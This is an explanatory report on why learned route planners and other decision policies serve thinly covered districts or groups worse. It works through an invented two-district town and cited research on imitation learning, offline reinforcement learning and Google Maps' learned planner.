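# Unequal performance of learned decision policies trained on data that leaves out places or groups

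## What is a learned policy, and what can its training data miss?

A route planner can learn which roads to recommend from records of past trips. If the records come from only some districts of a city but the operator offers the planner in all of them, people in the remaining districts get routes based on little or no evidence about their own streets. The routes may still be good, because streets in different districts have a lot in common. But where the streets differ, the training data doesn't show how, and the people who live there have slower trips.

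Learned planners are already used at a very large scale. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes one that improved route quality by 16 to 24% worldwide. Unequal performance can also arise in self-driving cars, delivery robots and any other system that learns to act from data gathered in some places and then acts in others.

### States, actions and returns

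A policy is a rule that maps the situation a system is in, called the state, to the action it takes. For a route planner, the state might be the junction the traveller has reached, the destination and the time of day, and the action is the road to take next. Each action leads to a new state and earns a reward, a number for how good that step was. A planner meant to save time could get a reward of −1 for every minute on the road. An episode is one complete run, such as a trip, and the return is the total reward over the episode, so a 12-minute trip would have a return of −12.

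Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023) set out the standard formal version, the Markov decision process, in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" means that the outcome of an action depends only on the current state, not on earlier states. A policy π is a function from S to A, and its value V^π(s) is the expected return from starting in s and following π. In problems that never end, researchers shrink later rewards by a discount factor so that the sum stays finite. A trip ends, so its return can be a plain sum.

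Some places are harder than others under any policy. A policy's regret in a place is V* − V^π, the amount by which its value falls short of V*, the best value that any policy could reach there. Che (2025) scores policies by this difference in *A Tutorial*, an introduction to the theory of learning from fixed data, and calls it suboptimality. In other work, as Steier (2026) explains in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, "regret" usually means the total loss a system runs up while it is learning. The return gap between two districts is the difference in their expected returns, and it includes the minutes that no planner could have saved, which regret leaves out.

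### Learning from records

A conventional route planner searches for the path whose road weights, set by engineers, have the lowest total. A learned planner gets its weights or its choices from the records, in one of several ways.

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded human decisions, so a driving policy turns right where the recorded drivers did. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the penalties and preferences that would explain the decisions, then uses them to plan. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed log of past decisions and their results to search for the policy with the highest return, without running new trials.

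The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of imitation learning, using the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A robot that copies an expert's turns, a method called "behavior cloning", can fail at any intersection the expert never visited. A robot that infers the expert's preferences might find that the expert favours roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, and it can look for such roads anywhere. This advantage holds only if speed limits and stop signs predict a quick trip in a new district as well as they did where the expert drove.

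Offline reinforcement learning appeals to engineers where trying out an unfinished policy would be risky or expensive, as in Che's examples of healthcare and autonomous driving. The drawback, as Steier points out, is that a system learning from a fixed log cannot collect new data about unfamiliar situations, as a system that explores can.

Coverage is the extent to which the training data include the situations met in use, by place or group. The number of records is only a rough guide to coverage. A district might contribute thousands of trips, all of them along the main road, and leave the log with nothing about its side streets. Coverage therefore also depends on the state visitation distribution, which is how often a policy reaches each situation over an episode. A new policy that sends people down side streets will visit states that the old drivers avoided. Che makes the related theoretical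 point that learning to act needs a different kind of coverage from learning to predict, because the data have to show which action to take at each state on the way to the reward.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which a policy is used and those in its training data. Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021) observe in *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most machine-learning research assumes there is no such shift. Their example is a robot arm that has learned to pick up one type of object at one spot on a factory line and would most likely fail to adapt if either changed. Moving a route planner to a new district is also a distribution shift. Using it there without further training is called zero-shot transfer. A fair test of zero-shot transfer to a new district needs a geographically disjoint split, a division of the data in which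 no test location also appears in training.

### What "biased data" can mean

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, argue that "biased data", which people often blame for unequal results, covers too many different problems to be a useful term. They give the example of two engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses more smiles on women than on men because it was trained on too few pictures of women. She collects more, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that learned from people's ratings to predict how suitable job candidates are, and it seldom rates women as suitable. He also collects many more records of women, but the model doesn't improve. It already had plenty of ratings, but the ratings themselves were skewed, and the new ones repeated the skew.

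The smile detector's problem is missing coverage, which Suresh and Guttag call representation bias. They describe several ways it comes about. Data from smartphone apps can under-represent poorer and older people, who are less likely to own a smartphone, and a planner that learns from phone traces would have the same gap. Data that represent Boston well may not represent Indianapolis. ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, took about 45% of its images from the United States and only 2.1% from India, and a classifier trained on it did worse on Indian and Pakistani pictures in categories such as "bridegroom". Even when a sample accurately reflects the population, a group that makes up 5% of the population will make up only about 5% of the sample, and the model will probably be less reliable for that group.

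Training data can also record past unfair decisions, which is a different problem from leaving out places or groups. Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015), in *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, had three Black and three White men step up to a crossing while observers counted the cars that drove past. Over 88 crossings, twice as many cars passed the Black pedestrians, who waited 32% longer. Six pedestrians are too few for a precise figure, but the direction of the difference is clear enough to worry anyone who trains a car on human driving. A car trained on data from those streets could learn to stop less often for Black pedestrians even if the data covered them thoroughly. Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021), in *From Learning to Relearning*, make this argument about robots that learn to move among people by mimicking them. According to Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues (2022),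 in *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning*, deleting the labels for race or gender doesn't solve the problem, because a model can pick up the same information from other features of the data.

Some developers now use general-purpose language models to guide driving decisions, and these models may bring their own biases. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on 3,157 written street scenes, each with a pedestrian about to cross, and varied only the description of the pedestrian. Qwen-3 chose to stop 92% of the time when the text gave no gender and 61% of the time when it described a woman. Mistral stopped slightly more often for women (98%) than for men (97%), and GPT-4o showed few significant differences. The models clearly respond to who is crossing, but it is less clear whether they got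 this from human driving, because the pattern varies between models and the study did not look for the cause.

Finally, the measurements may be less accurate for some people than for others. In an example from Suresh and Guttag, managers watch one group of factory workers more closely than the rest, so they find more errors in that group even if it doesn't make more. Similarly, in routing, tall buildings in a district could make satellite positions inaccurate, so the log would contain plenty of trips there but with the wrong times.

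This report focuses on missing coverage, but a system can have several of these problems at once, and the boundaries between them are not sharp. Suresh and Guttag, for example, classify the hiring model as a measurement problem because they consider a rating a poor stand-in for a qualification. The problems are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. Collecting more trips from a neglected district will help if the data had too few, but it will do little if the drivers behaved unfairly or the clocks were wrong.

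### Unequal and unfair

An unequal result is a difference in how well a policy serves two places or groups. Calling it unfair takes a further argument. If a river runs through one district and has a single bridge, trips there will be slower under any planner, so the planner is hardly the cause. Londoño and colleagues consider different outputs unfair when there is no valid reason for the difference.

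Data alone cannot settle what counts as valid. Nashed and colleagues describe fairness as an essentially contested idea. Some people take it to mean that similar individuals should get similar treatment, and others that different groups should. Treating everybody the same does not guarantee a fair result either. Hurtado and colleagues give the example of a bank that grants credit to every applicant, which treats them all equally but harms the ones who cannot repay. A planner that applies one rule to every street in a city can be criticized for the same reason if the rule suits only some of the streets. An operator that had no data from the other streets has a better excuse if it could not have collected any than if it never tried.

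### Why sequences of decisions are different

*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that most research on fairness in machine learning has dealt with one-off classification, in which a system sorts each application or photograph independently. A policy makes decisions that depend on one another. Nashed and colleagues give the example of a power plant that supplies several neighbourhoods. The plant can raise or lower its price, and it can cut a neighbourhood off when demand exceeds what it can generate. Judging each price by itself would miss that a price rise now changes demand in the next period, and therefore whether the plant needs to cut anybody off.

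Trips work in the same way. A wrong turn determines the next junction, which the data may cover even less well, so errors can compound. This also makes the share of correct decisions a poor guide to quality. Ten wrong turns onto parallel streets may cause no delay, while one wrong turn onto a motorway can add twenty minutes. The traveller cares about the return over the whole trip, so a comparison between districts has to start with that return.

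A system's decisions can also affect what it learns later. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, describe a bank that turns down a loan and so never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. If the bank has excluded a group in the past, it has less data on that group and makes less certain predictions about its members. Similarly, if a planner never recommends a street, few of its users will drive down it and record how long it takes.

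### A town with two districts

In an invented example, a town has two districts, North and South, and its planner learns from a log of 10,000 trips, of which 9,500 were in North and 500 in South. In each district, a traveller can take either a main road or a side street to the same destination. The map lists the same times for both districts, but the side street in South is much slower than the map indicates.

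| Road | Listed time | Actual time in North | Actual time in South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Side street | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 8 minutes |

The reward is minus one per minute, so a trip on the main road has a return of −6 in either district. The side street is the better choice in North, and the main road is better in South.

The log records the true duration of every trip in both South and North, and no driver in it treated anyone unfairly. The listing for South's side street is wrong, and the log has too few trips along that street for the planner to detect the error. South makes up 5% of the log. People there may travel little, or South may account for half of the town's traffic but have fewer phones that report it.

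## How does thin coverage turn into worse decisions?

In the invented town of North and South, the logged times were accurate and the drivers were fair, but the planner could still give people in South bad advice. Thin coverage can cause this in several ways, and the example is simple enough to show most of them with numbers.

### One estimate for both districts

If 4% of drivers in each district take the side street, the log of 10,000 trips holds 380 side-street trips from North and 20 from South. The planner multiplies the listed time of 4 minutes by a slowness factor, which is the actual time divided by the listed time. The true factor is 1 in North and 2 in South.

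If the planner has a single factor c for the whole town and fits it by squared error, it chooses the c that minimizes

0.95(c − 1)² + 0.05(c − 2)².

The minimum is at the weighted average, 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.05. The planner therefore predicts 4.2 minutes for the side street in both districts and, because the main road takes 6 minutes, sends everybody down the side street. This is the right advice in North, but people in South spend 8 minutes on a trip that could have taken 6, so their regret is 2 minutes per trip.

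The problem adds little to the town-wide average regret. If 5% of the planner's users are in South, that average is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 minutes, or six seconds, per trip.

More data in the same proportions would not help, because a log of ten million trips would also give a factor of 1.05. If more than half of the side-street trips came from South, the factor would pass 1.5 and the planner would recommend South's main road. But it would also send people in North to their main road, and they would lose 2 minutes each. No single factor gives both districts the right road, so the planner needs a way to distinguish the two side streets, such as a separate factor for each district or a record of whatever makes South's street slow.

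A shared model can also serve a minority worse when the same rule holds for everybody. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows this for a straight line fitted to inputs with random measurement error. The error flattens the line and pulls predictions towards the population average, so predictions are least accurate for groups whose own average is far from it. The majority has more influence on the population average, so the line tends to suit the majority better. For example, a planner that predicts delays from unreliable traffic counts would underestimate delays in an unusually busy district, even if each extra car caused the same delay everywhere.

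### A separate estimate from very few trips

Giving each district its own factor removes the compromise, but South's factor then depends on South's trips alone. The average of n independent trip times has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single trip time. The standard error is roughly how far the average is likely to be from the true average. If σ is 2 minutes, the standard errors are as follows.

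| Trips recorded on the street | Standard error of the average time |
|---|---|
| 9,500 | 0.02 minutes (1 second) |
| 500 | 0.09 minutes (5 seconds) |
| 20 | 0.45 minutes (27 seconds) |

The first two rows, for North and South, assume that every logged trip used the side street. The last row uses South's actual data. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of trips, so halving it takes four times as many trips.

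In this example, 20 trips are too few to shift the shared factor, but their own average puts South's side street at 8 minutes, give or take half a minute, which is enough to show that it is slower than the main road. Random error matters more when the two roads take similar times. If the side street took 6.5 minutes, the average of 20 trips would fall below the main road's 6 minutes about 13% of the time, assuming a bell-shaped error, and the planner would then send all of South the slower way. This would add only half a minute to each trip, and with 500 trips of data it would almost never happen.

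The risk grows with the number of roads to choose from. Suppose South has ten side streets, each taking 6.5 minutes and each with 20 recorded trips. The chance that at least one of the ten averages falls below 6 minutes is about 76%. The planner picks the street with the lowest average, which is lowest only by chance because all ten are equally fast. In a district with few recorded trips, a planner that compares many routes will often pick out shortcuts that don't save time.

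The planner therefore has to weigh a shared estimate that may be wrong for South against a separate one that is unsteady. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) found this trade-off in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* when they fitted a separate classifier for each group. Error rates rose for both groups because neither classifier could learn from the other group's records. A planner can also blend the two approaches, with a South factor that starts near the town's average and moves away from it as trips accumulate.

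### Bias, variance and noise

Chen and colleagues put the compromise and the random error into one formula. The expected error for group a is

error(a) = noise(a) + bias(a) + variance(a),

and the gap between two groups is the size of the difference in noise plus the difference in bias plus the difference in variance.

If the training data were collected many times and a new model trained each time, the models' predictions would differ. Bias is the difference between their average prediction and the best possible prediction from the same inputs. Variance is the error that comes from individual models scattering around that average. Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible prediction, because outcomes vary from trip to trip for reasons that the inputs don't capture. Having few trips in the training data therefore means high variance rather than high noise.

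Applied to predicted side-street times in the town, with errors in squared minutes, the split looks like this.

| Planner | District | Noise | Bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared factor | North | 4 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 4.05 |
| One shared factor | South | 4 | 14.44 | 0.01 | 18.45 |
| Separate factors | North | 4 | 0 | 0.01 | 4.01 |
| Separate factors | South | 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 4.20 |

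The bias, variance and noise terms add up when error is measured as squared error. When a prediction can only be right or wrong, Chen and colleagues have to weight the terms. Variance can then reduce a group's error, because if a model is usually wrong about someone, variation in its predictions will occasionally make it right.

The split is useful because each term has a different remedy. A large difference in bias suggests that the model is too rigid to fit both groups. Developers can reduce a difference in variance by collecting more records from the group with the higher variance. A difference in noise will remain even with a better model or more records of the same kind, so developers have to measure something new, such as whether a trip fell in school hours. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, a model can equalize the groups' errors only with extra information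 or by predicting less well than it could.

A group's share of the data is a poor predictor of a model's error for that group. Chen and colleagues trained a model on the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients to predict who would die in hospital. White patients made up 71% of the data, but the error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4%, and highest for patients of "Other" ethnicity, who made up 15%. Death rates did not explain the differences either, since Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%) but the model's error for the two groups was very different. A small share is a reason to check a group's results, though the model may perform well for that group.

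The formula also describes predictions, but people in South care about routes. A bad prediction does no harm unless it changes the choice of road. If South's side street took 5.9 minutes, the shared factor would underestimate the time by 1.7 minutes and the advice would still be correct. The formula also treats each prediction separately, but a trip involves many linked decisions.

### How errors build up over a trip

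If a policy makes the wrong choice 1% of the time, its chance of making at least one error over a trip with 50 decisions is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is 4.9%. If the higher rate applied in South and the lower one in North, about two in five trips in South would include a mistake, compared with about one in twenty in North.

This calculation assumes that a mistake doesn't make the next one more likely. In imitation learning it often does. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the losses of a policy trained to copy an expert can grow with the square of the number of decisions. Training keeps the policy's error rate, ε, low in the states the expert visited. A mistake can take the policy to a state the expert never visited, where training doesn't limit its errors, and in the worst case every later decision is wrong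 too. The first mistake can come at any of T decisions, with a probability of at most ε each time, and it can spoil at most T decisions. The expected loss is therefore at most εT².

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the result as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost of an episode, π is the learned policy, π* is the expert's, and each decision costs between 0 and 1. They add that the bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the losses really do grow this fast. For a trip of 50 decisions, the numbers are as follows.

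| | 0.1% error rate | 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one error | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| Expected wrong decisions if the policy recovers at once | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Expected wrong decisions if it never recovers | 1.3 | 10.9 |
| Upper bound, T²ε | 2.5 | 25 |

Thin coverage probably both raises the error rate in South and makes errors there harder to recover from. After a wrong turn in North, a traveller is likely to be on a street that another recorded driver used, so the policy has an example to follow, but in South there may be no example.

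The harm a mistake does also depends on the roads. Ross and colleagues prove a better bound, uTε, for a policy whose error rate is ε in the states it reaches by itself. Here u is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a grid of short blocks, u is small because the next turn corrects the mistake. On a motorway with distant exits, u can be as large as the rest of the trip, and the new bound is then no better than the old one.

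To get a low error rate in those states, the policy needs to learn what the expert would do there. Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Engineers first train a policy on the expert's runs. They then let the policy act, record the states it reaches, and ask the expert for the right action in each. They add the answers to the data, retrain, and repeat.

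One test used a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off the edge. A human expert provided the correct steering, and the learned controller adjusted the steering five times a second from a shrunken image of the screen. Training on more of the expert's laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and the controller learned little from them about how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each adding about 1,000 data points, the kart no longer fell off at all. In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the policy trained to copy the expert often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. More recordings of the expert made no difference there either.

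The same thing could happen in South if the extra trips all kept to the main road. Expert corrections would show what to do after a wrong turn, but an expert can provide them only after an unfinished policy has made mistakes. Even so, *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still calls this method a standard way to reduce compounding errors. Another approach is to have the policy commit to several actions at a time, which leaves it with fewer decisions to get wrong.

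For choices between separate options, such as left or right, the squared growth is a worst case. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, cite work showing that the right training objective can remove the effect of trip length in some situations. They find a more serious problem for actions on a continuous scale, such as the angle of a steering wheel. They construct problems in which any policy of a common simple type (smooth and without randomness) makes errors in use that are exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its errors on the training data, even in systems where small disturbances die out by themselves. This happens because the expert's data can fit two different versions of how the vehicle responds, and a policy that imitates the expert well will be unstable in one of them. In a simulation of one such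 problem, applying no control eventually did better than every learned policy.

The result covers behavior cloning, and also inverse and offline reinforcement learning if they get no further contact with the environment. The two remedies are more complex policies, including ones that commit to several actions at a time, and better coverage. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain copying works if the expert's demonstrations are spread out enough to include small departures from the ideal path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. The mathematical cases are deliberately difficult and don't establish how often real cars behave this way. But they suggest that a steering policy needs variety in its data more than volume, and a place with few recorded drives is likely to have less of both.

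### Roads that the log never shows

Offline reinforcement learning can improve on the recorded drivers, but only if the log shows what happened when somebody tried the better option.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives the basic condition for using a log of drivers' decisions to value a new policy. Let π_D(a | s) be the probability that the logged drivers took action a in state s, and π(a | s) the same probability under the new policy. The condition is that π_D(a | s) > 0 wherever π(a | s) > 0, which means the logged drivers must at least sometimes have done whatever the new policy would do. An analyst can then reweight the log, counting each decision π/π_D times.

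In South, 4% of the logged drivers took the side street. To value a policy that always takes it, the analyst counts each of those trips 1/0.04 = 25 times and ignores the rest, so the estimate for the whole district depends on 20 trips. If nobody in South had taken the side street, the weight would be 1 divided by 0, and reweighting could not produce an estimate. The planner could still guess from similar streets in North, but in this town the guess would be wrong.

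The condition has to hold inside each group. If side streets made up 4% of the town's trips but all of those trips were in North, a check on the town as a whole would miss the lack of side-street trips everywhere else.

Longer trips make reweighting much harder because the weights multiply. If the logged drivers chose between two roads at random at every junction, only one trip in 1,024 would follow a given route through ten junctions. Jiang and Xie call this the "curse of horizon". Combining records from different trips that passed the same junction avoids the problem, and is valid if the outcome depends only on the current state. The log then has to cover every turn on the route, but not all in one trip. This could help a district like South. Even if few trips start there, drivers passing through from elsewhere could leave decent records of its junctions.

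Theorists distinguish between two levels of coverage. All-policy coverage means the log has enough data to evaluate every policy the system might consider, while single-policy coverage means it has enough to evaluate one particular policy, ideally a very good one. Single-policy coverage is far easier to achieve, but it leaves some actions with little or no data. As Che explains, an algorithm can then give those actions unrealistically high values, as in the example of the ten false shortcuts.

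### What caution does to a thinly covered district

The usual defence is pessimism. The algorithm lowers its estimate of each action's value according to how uncertain that estimate is, then picks the action with the highest adjusted estimate. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives the example of a system that recommends medical treatments. Without pessimism, the system might recommend a treatment that looked effective in a handful of cases but is unproven or unsafe.

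Pessimism works well against false shortcuts. Suppose the planner adds two standard errors to every average time before comparing roads. If South has ten side streets that each take 6.5 minutes and have 20 trips, and its other 300 trips are on the main road, the chance of choosing a false shortcut drops from about 76% to about 5%.

The problem arises when the shortcut really is faster. Suppose that, unlike in the original example, the side street takes 5.5 minutes in both districts, half a minute less than the main road. As before, 4% of drivers use it. If the recorded averages happen to be exactly right, the cautious planner compares these times.

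| District | Main road, with margin | Side street, with margin | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 6.04 minutes | 5.71 minutes | Side street |
| South | 6.18 minutes | 6.39 minutes | Main road |

North and South have identical streets and the same rule, but the rule recommends the shortcut only in North. Fifteen more side-street trips in South would change the advice there.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain why caution can't fully make up for thin coverage. Apart from optimization errors, they split a policy's shortfall into two parts. "Spurious correlation" is the loss from actions that look good by chance, and pessimism eliminates it. "Intrinsic uncertainty" is the loss that remains, and it depends only on how well the data cover what the best policy would do. They prove that, for a standard class of problems, no method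 can remove this second part.

Results for a neglected group therefore depend heavily on how good the old decisions were. Pessimism tends to keep people on the roads that past drivers used. A small log may be enough if those drivers mostly chose well. But if hardly anybody took the best route, the group stays on a worse one, and a cleverer algorithm can't fix that without more data or a justified assumption about the missing streets.

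Adding a fairness goal doesn't get around the limit either. *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ju, Ghosh and Shroff, 2023) presents a pessimistic offline method that keeps a separate value for each person or group that a policy affects. It can maximize the lowest of these values instead of their sum. In their analysis, how far the learned policy falls short of the best fair policy still depends on the intrinsic uncertainty in the data, multiplied by a factor for the type of fairness. A planner designed to prioritize South therefore still needs data on which of South's roads are fast.

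### When the goal is the average

Most policies are trained to maximize average reward, which can widen a gap between groups even where the log covers every action for every group. The best evidence comes from *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, October 2025), which studies problems where a system makes one decision per person and learns from a fixed log. The paper builds these problems from three ordinary datasets. The first uses census records on 48,759 adults to predict whether each earns over $50,000. The other two cover drug use (1,876 people) and exam grades (2,392 students), each with four possible answers. The policy picks an answer based on a person's details, and the reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The log shows only the answer an earlier policy picked and whether it was correct.

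Some logs came from a policy that answered at random, and others came from a biased policy that gave the same answer 90% of the time. Guo and colleagues trained new policies on these logs to maximize average reward, with no fairness condition. The gaps in average reward between groups changed as follows.

| Data and groups compared | Random log: gap before → after | Biased log: gap before → after |
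|---|---|---|
| Income, by gender | 0.003 → 0.165 | 0.114 → 0.172 |
| Income, by race | 0.002 → 0.084 | 0.065 → 0.092 |
| Drug use, by gender | 0.021 → 0.089 | 0.089 → 0.094 |
| Drug use, by education | 0.006 → 0.086 | 0.131 → 0.072 |
| Exam grades, by parents' education | 0.021 → 0.138 | 0.036 → 0.158 |

(One table in the paper swaps the labels for gender and race in the income data. The version here follows the others.)

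The largest increase, from 0.003 to 0.165, looks more dramatic than it is because the starting policy chose at random. A policy that picks between two answers at random is right half the time for everybody, so its gap is close to zero. Any policy that learns something will do better than chance, but it is unlikely to improve equally for both groups. Here both groups gained a lot, one going from 50% correct to 90% and the other from 50% to 74%. The biased logs are a fairer test because most of their gaps started well above zero. The gap still widened in four of the five comparisons, though very little in one, and it shrank by almost half in the fifth.

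Part of the income gap probably doesn't come from learning from a log. Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on a smaller version of the same census data, and its training data included the correct answer for every person. Its error rate was still about 8.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. One of their estimates of the noise was 10 to 19% for men and 4 to 7% for women, which suggests that men's incomes are harder to predict from these records. Guo and colleagues did not split their gaps into bias, variance and noise, so their results don't show how much of the widening better data could have prevented.

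They also used real records of 320,120 prescription reminders to choose when to message patients that their medicine was ready. In those records, 73% of women and 69% of men picked up their prescriptions. The policy trained for the highest average raised these rates to an estimated 80% and 73%, so the gap grew from 4 points to 7. A version with a limit on the gap reached 79% and 75%, which shows that the first policy had missed some of the improvement available to men.

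## Do learned route planners work outside the region they learned from?

Learned route planners can often run in a region they have never seen, but the tests so far suggest they do worse there than planners trained on local trips. The most direct evidence comes from *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, which tested planners trained in one part of the world in other parts. Travel-time forecasting models also lose accuracy when researchers use them in a city they weren't trained on. There is much less evidence on planners trained with some trips from a district, but too few.

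### How Google's planner learns road costs

Google represents the world's roads as a graph with 200 million states, each a road segment. The actions are the permitted moves from one segment to the next. The training data are 110 million routes that people drove with navigation switched on. Google removed trips that contained loops, were unusually long or had poor satellite positioning data. The last filter could leave fewer trips from districts where tall buildings block the signal.

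Each link between segments has a reward of zero or less, so it works like a cost. Training adjusts the rewards until the planner's routes resemble the recorded ones:

1. Google starts with the rewards of a hand-tuned planner, which uses predicted travel times plus penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.
2. For each recorded trip, the algorithm works out which routes the current rewards favour between the same two points.
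3. It raises the rewards of links that the driver used and the planner would have avoided, and lowers the rewards of links that the planner favoured and the driver avoided.
4. It repeats this over many trips.

The classic version of the method adjusts a link's reward in proportion to D − P, where D is 1 if the driver used the link and 0 otherwise, and P is the probability that the planner would use it. Suppose a driver in South takes the main road, but the planner gives the side street a probability of 0.9. The side street's reward then falls in proportion to 0.9, and the main road's rises by the same amount. Google's version considers alternative routes for only the first ten steps and assumes the best path after that. It trained 70% faster than the classic version and was slightly more accurate.

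The reward for each link has two parts. A neural network calculates the first from features that roads have everywhere, such as length, surface, speed limit and road type. The second is a correction for that link, which stays at zero unless the recorded trips justify a change. These corrections can compensate for mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map listed a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. Enough people drove through for the planner to learn that the road was usable. On a street with few recorded trips, the same mistake would probably have gone uncorrected.

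Google trains a separate reward model for each region, then stores the reward of every link. When somebody asks for a route, an ordinary search finds the path with the highest total reward.

### How well its routes match people's trips

The study scores routes in two ways. Exact match is the share of trips for which the planner picks every segment the driver used. Overlap is the number of segments the planner's and driver's routes share, divided by the number that appear in either. If each route has ten segments and they share eight, the overlap is 8/12, or 67%, but the trip fails on exact match.

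| Planner | Driving worldwide: exact match | Driving worldwide: overlap | Two-wheelers in nine cities: exact match | Two-wheelers in nine cities: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest predicted route | 38.9% | 65.4% | 45.1% | 70.5% |
| Hand-tuned penalties added | 42.8% | 69.1% | 44.8% | 71.5% |
| Learned planner | 49.6% | 72.1% | 55.6% | 75.9% |

Google's headline 16% improvement for driving is a relative increase in exact match, from 42.8% to 49.6%. Overlap rose by only 3 percentage points. The test trips came from the same regions as the training trips, but on different dates, so these scores don't measure how well the planner works in a new place.

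The 24% improvement is for two-wheelers, such as mopeds and scooters. Google Maps offered two-wheeler navigation in only some regions, so Google had far fewer trips to learn from and could not train a worldwide model for two-wheelers. The hand-tuned penalties helped drivers but hardly changed exact match for two-wheelers. Riders therefore had more to gain from a learned planner than drivers did, but only where Google had recorded their trips.

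A match with a recorded trip also doesn't prove that a route is good. In the invented town, 96% of drivers in each district take the main road, so a planner that always recommends it would match 96% of trips in both. But its users in North would lose 2 minutes every trip, because the side street there is faster. Some drivers in Google's data were presumably following routes the app had suggested, since they had navigation on. Exact match also doesn't measure how long a detour takes.

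### One region's planner in another region

Google tested each region's model in the other regions, and performance dropped outside the home region. The paper shows the drop in a chart but doesn't give its size in the text. Harder roads can't by themselves explain the difference, since a local model and an imported one can be compared on the same roads.

The paper concludes that the models had learned local preferences. Drivers in one country may tolerate narrow roads that drivers elsewhere avoid. The features could also mean different things in different places. For example, an "unpaved" road might be passable in one region but best avoided in another. The chart can't distinguish between these explanations, but either would be a problem for the hope in Gammelli and colleagues' robotics textbook that a planner can apply an expert's preferences to new streets.

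Google considered training a planner in one small region and using it worldwide, but rejected the idea, partly because of this test. The other reason was that corrections for individual road links can't be transferred between regions. A correction learned for a gate in Nottingham doesn't apply to anything in Manila, so a planner used outside its training region loses the most accurate part of the model, even if route preferences are the same in both places.

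The test covers regions where the imported model had no local training data, so it doesn't show how much a planner loses when its own region has little data. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* has another chart showing nearly the same accuracy in large and small regions, but this may not answer that question either. The paper infers from this similarity and from the abundance of trips that sharing information between regions would bring little benefit.

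But "size" in this chart means the number of road states. A region with few roads could have thousands of trips per road, and a huge region could have very few. Testing coverage would mean comparing accuracy with the number of trips per road, and testing who gets left out would also require data on trips per resident or local income.

The regional averages can also hide delays in districts with few training trips, because those districts supply few test trips too, just as the town-wide average hid South's delays. The size of the areas used in an audit can also change the measured gap between groups. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) audited a model that predicts where people will go next, and estimated its accuracy for each racial group from the racial make-up of the areas where users live. With areas about the size of a postcode, the estimates were 39.0% for White users and 33.5% for Black users. With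 whole counties, they were 38.3% and 35.1%, so the gap shrank by about two-fifths although the model was the same.

### New destinations and new cities

Zhao and Liang (2022), in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, trained models on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 trips from a set of 24,470 taxi trips in a part of Shanghai with 712 road links. In one test, none of the destinations had appeared in training. A model that inferred drivers' preferences beat traditional route-choice models with only 100 training trips, and increasing the number from 1,000 to 10,000 improved it only slightly. A model that copied drivers' turns did much worse than the others when trained on 100 or 1,000 trips, but when trained on 10,000 it nearly matched them.

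This supports the idea that learning preferences takes less data than copying turns. However, the new destinations were on the same small road network, so the models may have already seen most of the streets leading to them. The researchers also chose an area with plenty of data and excluded trips of fewer than 15 links. They leave new cities to future research.

So far, little research has tested learned route planners outside the region they learned from. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, reviewed work published up to August 2026 and found limited evidence of transfer between road networks. Google's planner is the only road-route model that their summary table lists as tested in more than one city. They add that success with new destinations in Shanghai doesn't prove that drivers elsewhere have the same preferences.

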